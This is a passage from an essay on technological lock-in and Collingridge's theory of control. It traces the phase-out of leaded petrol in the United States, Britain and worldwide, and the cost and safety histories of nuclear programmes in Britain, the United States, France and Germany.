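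EPA's medical officers wanted a separate rule to protect health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the average lead in their petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon (0.13 grams per litre) within five years. Four days earlier, a full-page newspaper advertisement had shown oil pouring down a manhole and warned that removing lead would waste a million barrels a day, while EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeal court upheld the rule, ruling that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act before harm had occurred.

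After further delays, the limits took effect in October 1979. They applied to the average of all the petrol a refinery made, so a refiner could comply by selling more unleaded petrol without reducing the lead content of its leaded petrol. Even so, American refiners used 73% less lead in 1984 than in 1975, largely because drivers were scrapping their older cars.

In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Makers of lead additives argued that lead was disappearing anyway, and small refiners complained that they could not comply in time. Most of the refining industry wanted the rules gone, but some of the larger companies changed their minds. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, refiners that had already paid for plant to make high-octane unleaded petrol realised that they would gain more from holding competitors to the same limits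 than from deregulation. Investment that had once tied refiners to lead now gave some of them a reason to remove it. In 1982 EPA tightened the rules, setting a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol.

### The cut of 1985

The 1982 rule did not work as well as EPA had hoped. The agency had expected refiners to use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but by 1985 it had raised that forecast to 35.7 billion (EPA, 1985). The main reason was misfuelling, or drivers putting leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) lists misfuelling and engine tampering as two major factors behind the agency's next decision.

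A government survey in 1983 found that 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol had been filled with leaded, up from 13.5% the year before. Leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper than unleaded at the pump, although it was less than two cents cheaper to make. In a car with the latest type of converter, leaded petrol could raise hydrocarbon emissions by 500% and carbon monoxide by 300%.

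In March 1985 EPA lowered the lead limit from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50, starting that July, and to 0.10 (0.026 grams per litre), starting in January 1986. It allowed the last 0.10 grams to protect the valve seats of older engines. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, records EPA's conclusion from three studies that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon.

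Even that may have been overcautious. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) report in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the EPA's analysis of the rule, that the US Army switched trucks, construction equipment, motorcycles and generators to unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s and found no detectable increase in valve trouble. The Postal Service switched its heavy trucks in 1980 with the same result. Laboratory and track tests had found rapid wear, but only at sustained high speed or under heavy load. Most cars already on the road probably did not need the major engine work that McEvoy had expected, so in this respect British motoring depended less on lead than he thought.

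To estimate the cost of the new limit, Schwartz and his colleagues used a computer model of the American refining industry. They had it find the cheapest way to meet demand under the old lead limit, did the same for the new one, and subtracted. An error that affected both runs equally would cancel out. Their estimates for 1986 were:

| Effect of the rule in 1986 | $ million (1983 prices) |
|---|---|
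| Lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health | 600 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Cost of extra refining** | **608** |

The benefit from lower blood pressure was the least certain. Most of it came from an estimate that the rule would prevent about 5,000 deaths a year among white men aged 40 to 59, with each death valued at $1 million. The studies behind it were so new that EPA did not rely on them in setting the limit. Without this benefit, the total was still three times the cost. Motorists' savings on exhausts, spark plugs and oil changes would have justified the rule even if lead were harmless.

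The figure for children was probably much too low. The analysis predicted that the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood in 1986, and counted $3,500 per child for medical care and extra teaching. It left out lasting damage that teaching could not repair, and any benefit to children who already had less than 25 micrograms.

Cost-benefit analysis strengthened the case for stricter limits on lead in petrol, although officials and campaigners often expect it to weaken environmental rules. In a review of fifteen of its own analyses, EPA (2018) credited the lead study with the largest gain, $6.7 billion in net benefits, because the study had recommended a much stricter standard.

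### Trading in lead

The 1982 rules also let refineries trade lead allowances. For example, when the limit was 1.10 grams of lead per gallon, a small refinery that lacked the equipment to replace lead could sell petrol with 1.20 grams if it paid another refinery that sold the same amount of petrol with only 1.00 gram. From 1985 refineries could also save unused allowances, which was called banking, and use or sell them until the end of 1987.

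Refiners took to trading and banking quickly. Newell and Rogers report that the share of lead that was traded rose from about 7% in the third quarter of 1983 to more than 50% in the second quarter of 1987. EPA had expected refiners to bank 7.0 to 9.1 billion grams, saving up to $226 million, but they banked 10.6 billion. Economists estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars in total. The estimate is rough because EPA did not keep a full record of prices.

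Nobody had foreseen that service stations would join the trade in lead allowances. The rules counted anyone who blended petrol as a refinery, so large stations began adding alcohol to leaded petrol, which lowered the lead per gallon and earned them allowances to sell. Three hundred of these blenders were reporting trades by early 1985 and twice as many a year later, often with so many errors that EPA's computer system could not process the reports. The alcohol they used was an alternative that General Motors and its partners had passed over in favour of lead in the 1920s.

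Most of the lead would have disappeared from petrol without these rules for refineries, though more slowly. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the rules accounted for 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The rest came mainly from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that had catalytic converters. On the same evidence, the rules and car replacement together had cut lead as much by 1981 as replacement alone would have by about 1987.

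Refiners replaced about a third of the lost octane with other additives, mainly methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE). They got another 40% from isomerisation, which rearranges the molecules in the light part of petrol to make it resist knock better, and most of the rest from other refinery processes. MTBE later leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and several states banned it. Replacing lead was itself a decision under ignorance, and it went wrong in a way that the people doing it had not been looking for.

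### Britain and the German forests

European law prevented Britain from requiring unleaded petrol. A 1978 directive let each member state choose a limit between 0.15 and 0.40 grams of lead per litre, and no country could go below the lower figure, which was Germany's existing limit. In 1981 the British government decided to reduce its limit to 0.15. Nigel Haigh, who contributed an account of these years to Needleman and Gee, reports that the health and environment ministries had also argued for lead-free petrol but lost to transport, energy and the Treasury.

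The Campaign for Lead-free Air (CLEAR), a new pressure group with a millionaire's backing, then began to publicise the evidence and lobby politicians. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of independent advisers, reported that it knew of no other poison so widespread in people at levels above a tenth of those that cause symptoms. It recommended that Britain negotiate an end to the lower limit on lead in petrol and that all new cars run on unleaded petrol as soon as possible. The government accepted the recommendations within half an hour of publication. Haigh attributes the speed to the campaign and an approaching general election.

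Changing the directive required the agreement of the other member states, and the European Commission's first response was negative. But Germans were alarmed because their forests were dying, partly from air pollution. Germany needed catalytic converters to reduce nitrogen oxides from cars, and the converters required unleaded petrol. It backed the British proposal, as did the Netherlands and Denmark. A 1985 directive required every member state to have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989. Haigh calls it "pure chance" that the two concerns arose together, and wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

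Germany cut the tax on unleaded petrol in 1984 and again in 1986, and Britain cut it in 1987. From 1993, new petrol cars in the European Union had to meet emission limits that in practice required a catalytic converter. By 1995 unleaded petrol had more than 80% of the market in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands but less than 30% in France, Greece and Portugal. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol on 1 January 2000. For older cars, garages sold a replacement with a different additive to protect the valve seats.

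Poorer countries took longer, partly because of the trade in lead additives. Needleman and Gee report that former executives of Associated Octel, the British manufacturer, had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep allowing its product. The UN Environment Programme began a worldwide campaign against leaded petrol in 2002 and announced in August 2021 that its use in road vehicles had ended. Algeria, the last country to sell it, had stopped that July, almost a century after the first sale in 1923. The programme also said that ending leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, but that figure is extrapolated from studies of lead exposure.

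### The 1979 forecast and the later figures

McEvoy forecast that removing all lead from British petrol would cost at least $14,000 million in total, in 1976 prices. The EPA's figures are annual costs, in 1983 prices, for one step in reducing lead in the United States, a larger country. The two can be compared by cost per gram of lead removed.

At McEvoy's discount rate of 10%, $14,000 million is equivalent to $1,400 million a year. The 16.9 million tonnes of petrol that Britain used in 1976 would have contained about 10,300 tonnes of lead at 0.45 grams per litre. His forecast therefore works out at about 14 cents per gram of lead, or 24 cents in 1983 prices. For the American rule, Schwartz and colleagues put the refining cost in 1988 at $532 million. Without the rule, refiners would have used 35.7 billion grams of lead that year, and a cut from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon removes ten elevenths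 of it. The refining cost is therefore 1.6 cents per gram of lead removed.

| Estimate | Cents per gram of lead removed (approximate 1983 prices) |
|---|---|
| McEvoy, removing all lead in Britain | 24 |
| The same, with the 8% of extra crude oil applied to petrol only | 12 |
| McEvoy, cutting to 0.15 grams per litre in Britain | 5–9 |
| EPA, cutting to 0.10 grams per gallon in the United States | 1.6 |
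| Market price of American lead allowances after banking began | 2–5 |

The allowance price is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's model. Refiners who bought allowances at 2 to 5 cents per gram of lead must have found it more expensive than that to do without the lead, and those who sold must have found it cheaper. McEvoy's forecast for full removal was nearly five times the top of this range, but his forecast for a partial cut was close to it. He had recent figures from refiners for the partial cut, but for full removal he relied on older figures and on the doubtful assumption about crude oil, which alone may have doubled his total.

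His forecast also assumed that drivers would keep needing the same octane, and that refiners would buy extra crude oil every year to make unleaded petrol for the engines of 1976. Neither country did this. Ordinary American unleaded petrol was about as resistant to knock as British two-star, and the European directive of 1985 set a standard of 95 octane, where McEvoy had assumed about 98. Car makers designed new engines for these fuels, and the old engines wore out. EPA's estimated cost falls from $608 million in 1986 to $441 million in 1992 because, as old engines wore out, fewer cars would have used leaded petrol anyway.

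EPA's estimate covered only part of the full cost, so it does not show that McEvoy overestimated that cost fifteenfold. Its baseline was the American industry of 1985, which had already spent a decade investing in unleaded petrol, and the analysis found that refineries could meet the new limit with the equipment they had. It left out what refiners had spent before then, the converters, and the extra fuel that cars burned because of their lower compression ratios. McEvoy's figures on engine efficiency suggest that the extra fuel may have been the largest cost for motorists.

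American refineries were also better suited to the change. According to McEvoy, they turned about half of each barrel of crude into petrol, while European refineries turned 20 to 25% into petrol and had less of the plant that raises octane. He therefore warned against using American costs.

Germany is a closer comparison, though a less exact one. Needleman and Gee include a study by Hans von Storch and colleagues, who report that Germany's rules on lead seem to have had an insignificant effect on the economy as a whole. A cost that is insignificant nationally can still be large for a refinery. The study also reports that the costs claimed at the time were significantly biased by the interests behind them, which fits McEvoy's dependence on figures from oil companies and makers of lead additives.

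The final cuts were probably cheap, and McEvoy's figure for full removal was probably several times too high. The total cost of the change, from the first catalytic converters to the end of leaded petrol sales, is still unclear.

### What happened to people's blood

By 1985 EPA knew much more about the harm lead did than McEvoy had, partly because refiners had already removed much of the lead from American petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 a national health survey took blood from a large representative sample of Americans. Over those years refiners halved the lead they used in petrol, and the average lead level in people's blood fell by 37%.

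People also take in lead from paint, pipes and food cans, but blood lead followed petrol lead closely enough to rise each summer, when Americans drove more. The link held when Schwartz and colleagues allowed for income, diet and other sources of exposure. Researchers elsewhere had added lead with a distinctive mix of isotopes to petrol and looked for it in people's blood. Both methods suggested that petrol had supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. McEvoy had estimated about a third, using a model that counted only the exhaust lead that people breathe in.

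The introduction of cars with converters was therefore, in effect, the experiment that the 1926 committee had asked for. If the amount of lead in petrol had stayed constant, the statisticians would have had much less to compare. The first, partial reduction in lead was made for another reason, but it supplied the evidence for removing the rest.

Later surveys found a much larger fall. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000, according to Needleman and Gee. The share of children aged one to five with 10 micrograms or more fell from 77.8% in the late 1970s to 4.4% in the early 1990s. Manufacturers also took lead out of food cans and house paint, so its removal from petrol explains only part of the fall. If petrol had supplied half of the original 13.7 micrograms, it would account for about 7 of the 11.7 that disappeared.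 The gain in Britain is harder to measure, because the government stopped monitoring children's blood lead at about the time it began to encourage unleaded petrol.

Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the fall in lead exposure in the United States raised average IQ by five or six points, worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year. With about four million births a year, that is $25,000 to $75,000 per child, compared with the $3,500 benefit that EPA had counted for each child kept below its threshold. The estimate depends on how much income economists assume each IQ point adds, which is debatable. Even a tenth of the lower figure would be many times the cost of the refining.

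Children who grew up before the change did not benefit, because most effects of childhood lead exposure are permanent and doctors can do little to treat them. In 2022 McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The total is uncertain because they reconstructed past exposure from blood surveys and records of petrol use, then applied a relationship between lead and IQ from other studies. Lead from exhaust also stays in the soil for centuries.

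In Collingridge's terms, the control cost of leaded petrol was moderate, but the error cost was enormous. EPA estimated that a year's delay in 1986 would have cost between three and thirteen times as much as the year's refining, depending on whether effects on blood pressure were counted. Lead could be taken out of the fuel, but the injury it had caused was permanent, so a decision can look corrigible to the people who manage a technology but not be corrigible for those it harms. When a mistake injures people permanently, finding it early matters more than being able to undo it cheaply, and nobody had looked properly for the first forty years.

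### What made the change cheap

The change was cheap mainly because it was gradual. Garages sold leaded and unleaded petrol side by side, and most drivers switched when they bought a new car. Refiners could add equipment as demand for unleaded petrol grew. Nobody had to convert all the cars and refineries at once, which McEvoy's forecast for full removal had more or less assumed would be necessary. Lindblom recommended this kind of change in small steps. It was possible because cars wear out after ten or fifteen years and a new engine needs only to suit the fuel on sale when it is built.

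Entrenchment can therefore weaken as well as grow. Car makers had adapted their engines to lead over several generations of cars, and they adapted them to run without it in the same way. Collingridge was right that the response time was long. His account is less useful for predicting the control cost, which depends on whether people must scrap equipment early or can replace it when they would have anyway.

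Regulators planned some of this. They made sure that garages offered unleaded petrol, prescribed different nozzles for the two fuels, taxed them differently and announced limits in advance so that refiners could prepare. But they did not plan the most important condition, that the cure for smog happened to be incompatible with lead. Nor had they expected some refiners to defend the rules, or the state of German forests to determine what happened to British petrol. *Leading the Charge* observes that supporters of emissions trading had promoted it as a way to relieve companies of regulation, and that nobody had foreseen its use to justify keeping the regulation. Leaded petrol shows that people can remove an entrenched technology at a tolerable cost, but it is weak evidence that they can rely on doing so.

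Small aircraft lack these advantages, and most piston-engined aeroplanes still use leaded petrol. Their fuel, 100LL, is named for its "low lead" content, but it can contain up to 0.56 grams of lead per litre, more than British four-star did in 1979. Piston aircraft do not need catalytic converters, many are more than forty years old, and engine knock is far more dangerous in flight than on the road. Some aircraft could use lower-octane fuel, but the high-compression engines that need 100LL burn most of the fuel. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from piston aircraft endangers public health.

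American regulators and the aviation industry aim to eliminate leaded aviation petrol by the end of 2030. A 2024 law requires airports that already sold it to keep doing so until then or until a suitable unleaded replacement is available, whichever comes first, so that pilots are not left without safe fuel. The candidates include Swift Fuels' 100R, UL100E from LyondellBasell and VP Racing, and G100UL, which the Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2022 for all spark-ignition piston aeroplanes. Some aircraft owners have blamed G100UL for damage to paint and fuel-tank sealant, but its maker disputes this. Since 1 May 2025, companies in the European Union have needed specific authorisation to keep using tetraethyl lead to make aviation petrol.

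## Nuclear power stations in Britain, the United States and France

Nuclear power was inflexible from the start, whereas leaded petrol became hard to give up only later. Engineers knew before they built the first commercial stations that these would be large, slow to build and expensive. Governments could therefore have used Collingridge's four signs to recognise the inflexibility early, when nobody could yet tell how well reactors would perform. He made this argument in *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), which uses the nuclear histories of Britain, the United States and France to test two theories of how governments decide.

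Collingridge rejected synoptic rationality because planners could not have had the information it requires about fuel prices, demand and reactor performance decades ahead. Lindblom's method of small steps and bargaining did not work for nuclear power either, because a country cannot acquire a nuclear industry gradually. Collingridge kept Lindblom's method and concluded that governments should give up the technology. He thought the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, was even less flexible than ordinary reactors.

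### How the four signs work in a reactor programme

A reactor splits uranium atoms, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. Nuclear power stations are expensive to build, though their fuel is cheap.

Nuclear power stations have a long lead time because each must be designed, licensed and built to contain its radioactive material even when something breaks. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, warned that utilities wanting much nuclear power in the 1990s would have to order it before the end of the 1980s. They would therefore have to guess electricity demand about ten years ahead. They would also have to order their second and third stations before learning how the first one ran.

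Reactors have a large unit size because a bigger one should produce cheaper electricity, since the costs of the containment, control room and safety staff do not double when the output doubles. But a half-built reactor generates nothing, so a utility that needs less power than it expected cannot stop halfway and use what it has built.

High capital intensity makes delay expensive. Suppose a station costs £6 billion in wages and materials, spread evenly over six years, and the owner borrows the money at 7%. On opening day the owner owes about £7.2 billion. If the same work takes twelve years, the debt is about £8.9 billion, and the station has earned nothing in the extra six years. Many cost studies leave out this interest and quote an "overnight cost", which is what the station would cost if builders could finish it in one night.

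The special infrastructure includes nuclear fuel factories, waste stores and, for most reactor designs, enrichment plants, which increase the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. A country that gives up reactors has little other use for these facilities.

### Dungeness B

Britain's first commercial reactors, called Magnox after the magnesium alloy around their fuel, typically supplied the grid within four or five years of the start of construction, according to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, which counts 26 built between 1956 and 1971. But one design mistake took years to show. Designers had tested the materials inside the reactor against the hot carbon dioxide that carried the heat away, but overlooked certain bolts. In 1968 operators found the bolts corroding, according to *Going Critical* (Patterson, 1985), a history by a former Friends of the Earth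 campaigner. The only remedy was to run the reactors cooler, which operators did at all but one of the stations. The output of Wylfa, the largest, fell from a planned 1,190 megawatts to 840.

By then Britain had committed itself to a successor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR). The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that developed it, ran a pilot plant of about 30 megawatts at Windscale from 1963. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which supplied England and Wales, compared the AGR with American designs for a new station at Dungeness in Kent. It estimated that electricity would cost 0.457 old pence per kilowatt-hour from the AGR and 0.489 from the best American offer, about 7% more. But the board had added roughly 6.5% to the American figure because that reactor had to shut down for refuelling, while it expected the AGR to refuel while running. Without that addition, the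 estimates were about the same. Patterson notes that by 1985 no commercial AGR had managed to refuel a whole core at power.

Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, found in government archives that Alec Cairncross, head of the Government Economic Service, thought the assessment was biased towards the AGR. The board refused to give the Ministry of Power's scientific advisers the information they needed to check it. Others in the ministry feared that the reactor's pressure vessel design was unfinished, but the Treasury never heard of this, and its officials felt they lacked the expertise to object alone. Collingridge blamed this kind of secrecy and imbalance of expertise for protecting bad technical advice.

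In August 1965 the board ordered two reactors of 660 megawatts each, more than twenty times the size of the pilot plant. Atomic Power Constructions, the winning company, had bid without expecting to win and started construction with a preliminary design. The steel lining of the concrete pressure vessel warped, so the boilers did not fit, and workers had to dismantle and rebuild the upper half of its walls. Engineers also had to redesign the boilers. The dense, fast-moving gas then shook the fittings so hard that they might break. In March 1969, according to Hansard (1969), the first reactor was expected to be 22 months late, and by 1970 the company had collapsed.

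| Dungeness B | Plan in 1965 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor running | 1970 | Chain reaction December 1982, grid April 1983, commercial operation April 1985 |
| Cost in money of the day | £106 million | £570 million (1982 estimate) |
| Cost in 1965 prices | £106 million | £260 million (1982 estimate) |
| Output | 1,200 megawatts | 900 megawatts by May 1986 |

The costs come from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1982). Writers who say the station cost five times its estimate are including inflation. In real terms the cost rose about two and a half times, excluding the value of the electricity the station failed to supply for thirteen years. By May 1986 it had generated 4.6 million megawatt-hours in total (Hansard, 1986), about seven months of its originally planned output.

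The board went on to order AGRs for Hinkley Point in 1967, then for Hartlepool, and in 1970 for Heysham, and the Scottish board ordered a station at Hunterston. Rival consortia built them to different designs and solved similar problems separately. According to figures in Hansard (1975), the real cost estimate had risen by 1975 by 109% at Dungeness, 72% at Hartlepool, 33% at Hinkley Point and 23% at Heysham. No AGR station had yet supplied any power. In the notation of the household example, *d*, the time taken to discover a mistake, was longer than the interval between orders. The board therefore repeated its decision three times, and the Scottish board made the same one, before either could learn from Dungeness B.

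A slower programme was possible. Christopher Hinton, the board's first chairman, told a parliamentary committee in the early 1960s that with hindsight and a free hand he would have built a reactor every two or three years, perhaps with a small model of each new type in between. Hinton was an enthusiast for good engineering rather than an opponent of nuclear power, and his plan was close to what Collingridge would later recommend. The slower pace would have left the construction companies short of work, and the government had wanted more orders partly to prevent that.

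The last two AGR stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, weaken the case against the technology. One merged company built them to a common design in eight years, and Heysham 2 came within 5% of its original estimate. The American alternative also cost more than its supporters had expected. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that choosing AGRs over American reactors had cost Britain up to £2.1 billion. In Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, the physicist Richard Jones shows that Henderson's assumptions imply a price of about £800 million in 1987 money for an American-style station like Sizewell B. Britain paid £2 billion for Sizewell B. Henderson therefore probably overestimated the loss from choosing the wrong reactor, but his mistake supports Collingridge's wider point, because both of the board's options in 1965 were inflexible and nobody could predict what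 either would cost.

### American costs and cancelled orders

American utilities were mostly private companies, and they bought reactors from several manufacturers. NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, reported that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by nearly 18% a year over the previous decade. It expected the Shoreham plant, on Long Island, to cost at least five times the first estimate. The owner eventually spent about $6 billion on Shoreham but never ran it commercially, because the local authorities refused to help plan an evacuation.

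Inflation explains only part of this. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) cite a survey of American plants begun after 1970 that found an average overrun of 241% in overnight cost. They then examined 107 plants to estimate the learning rate, which economists usually define as the percentage by which cost falls each time total output doubles. Forecasters assume a rate of 1 to 10% for nuclear power. The American rate was minus 115%, meaning that cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of capacity.

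That average might have hidden improvement in particular models, so Eash-Gates and colleagues separated the four standard reactor designs that Americans had built most. All four became more expensive as utilities ordered more of them, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. For one design, they could also break down the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987, and about 72% of it came from indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules kept changing while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Collingridge's signs help to explain why this was so expensive. If a plant takes ten years to build, the rules are likely to change before it opens, and its owner pays interest while the builders comply.

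Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that American utilities made 40% of their reactor cancellations before March 1979, when a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, and borrowing was expensive. The accident, which many people blame for the cancellations, certainly made matters worse. By 1983, according to Power Magazine, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on the scrapped ones. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) puts all American cancellations at 172 gigawatts, more than the country's operating, retired and planned nuclear capacity combined.

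These cancellations show how quickly the control cost of a power station rises. Many of the reactors on the official American list of cancellations had no construction permit yet, so their owners had lost little more than design work and deposits. Duke Power lost $63 million when it gave up two reactors at Cherokee, according to Power Magazine (2018). Owners who waited longer lost $2.5 billion at Marble Hill and $4 billion at Midland. Cincinnati Gas & Electric had spent $1.6 billion and finished 97% of its Zimmer plant when it decided to convert the plant to coal.

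In the United States, dozens of companies judged their own demand and debts separately, and many withdrew early. This counts against Collingridge in one respect, because it was something like the mutual adjustment that he thought nuclear power made impossible. Britain had one dominant buyer, which kept ordering. The technology had the same four features in both countries, so institutions must explain part of the difference.

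Later projects had the same problems. Two reactors that the owners of Georgia's Vogtle station started in the 2010s cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. In 2017 the owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion, when they were less than 40% built. Industrial Info Resources' *Santee Cooper Seeks Buyers for Incomplete South Carolina Reactors* (2025) reports that by January 2025 one of those owners, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, was looking for someone to take over the site.

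### France

France did nearly everything that Collingridge advised against, and got a good result. In March 1974, after the price of oil had quadrupled, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a rapid programme of large reactors based on an American design. The state electricity company, EDF, connected 54 of them to the grid between 1977 and 1993 and another four later. The reactors have since supplied about two thirds to three quarters of French electricity. Generating electricity in France emits less than a fifth as much carbon dioxide per unit as in Germany.

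EDF built the reactors in series, with one main supplier and few changes within each series. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the standard 900-megawatt reactors typically took 65 to 90 months to build and that their cost rose only modestly. By the late 1970s, American plants of the same type routinely took 150 to 200 months.

Whether French costs rose with experience is disputed. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler concluded that they had, and called the programme a case of "negative learning". In 2012 the French state audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published EDF's costs. In 2010 prices, construction had cost about €1.1 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, the first station in the programme, and €2.1 million at Chooz, one of the last. But it had cost only about €1.4 million at Civaux, which EDF built to the same design as Chooz and finished later.

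Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, used the French audit in a study of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that the United States was an outlier, and that costs had risen much less in many other countries and had fallen in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied that the study's French total of €73 billion left out €10 billion of engineering and pre-opening costs and €23 billion of interest, which brought it to €106 billion. They also complained that nobody could check the data, and that the favourable Korean figures came from the utility that had built the plants.

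Grubler was defending his own earlier finding, and two of the three people who wrote the 2016 study worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power and has since put the data online. The missing billions affect the French total but make little difference to the comparison with America. France built about 63 gigawatts, so €83 billion without interest is about €1,300 per kilowatt, while the most expensive American plants cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt on the same basis. The evidence on the cost trend best fits a position between the two sides. French costs rose when EDF moved to larger and more complex models, but Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel, whom Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, found that costs fell when the same firm repeated the same model.

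The French programme turned out well, but that does not make the decision corrigible. The programme was a large bet that France could have lost. If oil had become cheap again in 1976, or if the chosen design had had a fault like that of the British bolts, EDF would have had dozens of reactors under construction before anyone knew. A fault of this kind did appear in late 2021, when inspectors found cracks in safety pipework at one of the newest stations, and EDF had to shut other reactors to look for more. These shutdowns and delayed maintenance cut French nuclear output from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, during a European gas shortage. EDF repaired most of the affected reactors within about two years.

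However, the French case shows a gap in Collingridge's reasoning. He asked how much harm a decision would do if it had unforeseen bad effects, but a decision can also have unforeseen benefits. French nuclear power stations reduced carbon emissions, although Messmer's aim was independence from oil and few people in 1974 were choosing power stations for the sake of the climate. Countries that stayed with coal kept more options open, but they did great harm that their planners had not counted.

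France could not match its earlier pace when it returned to building reactors after a break. EDF started a larger new reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to open it in 2012, but did not connect it to the grid until December 2024. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C cites a company estimate that it cost €12.7 billion, about €9 billion over the original budget. The skills and suppliers that make reactors cheaper to build in series are a kind of special infrastructure, and a country loses them when orders stop.

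### The safety record

Edward Parson, an American scholar of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that nuclear power is a success of risk management, although many people in the 1970s expected its worst mistakes to be accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. At Fukushima in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami wrecked three reactors in March 2011, projected radiation deaths also round to zero. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 35 people soon afterward, and scientists expect about 4,000 early deaths from cancer.

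Parson compares this with air pollution from American coal-fired power stations, which killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. He writes that even with three Chernobyls a year, a nuclear-powered America would have saved thousands of lives. His 2010 figure supports a saving of only about a thousand, which still favours nuclear power. He attributes the safety record to conditions that make reactors easier to control than most technologies. Reactors are few, competent organisations run them, engineers can add several layers of protection, and nearly everyone agrees that they need close supervision.

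The error cost includes more than deaths from radiation. Parson counts about fifty deaths from the Fukushima evacuation, while Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 in the prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, clean-up and dismantling would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, so a single accident can cost more than a fleet of reactors.

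Parson's objection defeats the idea that a technology with all four signs must be dangerous, but it leaves the 1983 argument about money and flexibility largely intact. Safety and cost are connected, because the effort to make American reactors safe was part of what made them expensive. If coal is the alternative, the decision not to build reactors also has a large error cost, which falls on people who breathe the smoke.

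### Germany's exit

Germany has gone further than any other large economy in reversing a decision to use nuclear power. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years in 2010, but reversed its policy within days of the Fukushima accident. It ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid, an eighth stayed shut, and parliament voted to close the other nine by the end of 2022. When Russia cut off gas supplies, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

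The response time was twelve years from the 2011 decision, or nearly twenty-three from the original agreement. The direct control cost was small. Germany's constitutional court upheld the exit in 2016 but ruled that the government owed the owners some compensation for wasted investment and for generation rights they could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion, most of it to Vattenfall and RWE. As with leaded petrol, reversal was cheap for the companies partly because they had time to get most of the use out of equipment they already owned.

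The larger cost fell on other people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from German power stations to model how each would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal-fired stations and imports had replaced most of the missing electricity. In a 2019 working paper they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The change shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about pollution and the value of a life. Even at the lowest estimate, one year of the exit cost more than all the compensation.

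Germany's wind and solar farms could have displaced more coal if its reactors had kept running. Defenders of the exit reply that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2022, annual nuclear output fell by about 106 terawatt-hours, renewable output rose by about 150, and coal-fired output fell by about 80. Coal power emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so using the lost 106 terawatt-hours to replace it would have saved up to about 100 million tonnes a year. The defenders' better argument is that the coalition that negotiated the exit also passed the law that paid for Germany's early wind and solar farms, and might not have done one without the other. Nobody can test that, or say exactly what the avoided risk of an accident was worth, though Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that a government would have to overestimate that risk greatly to justify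 the exit.

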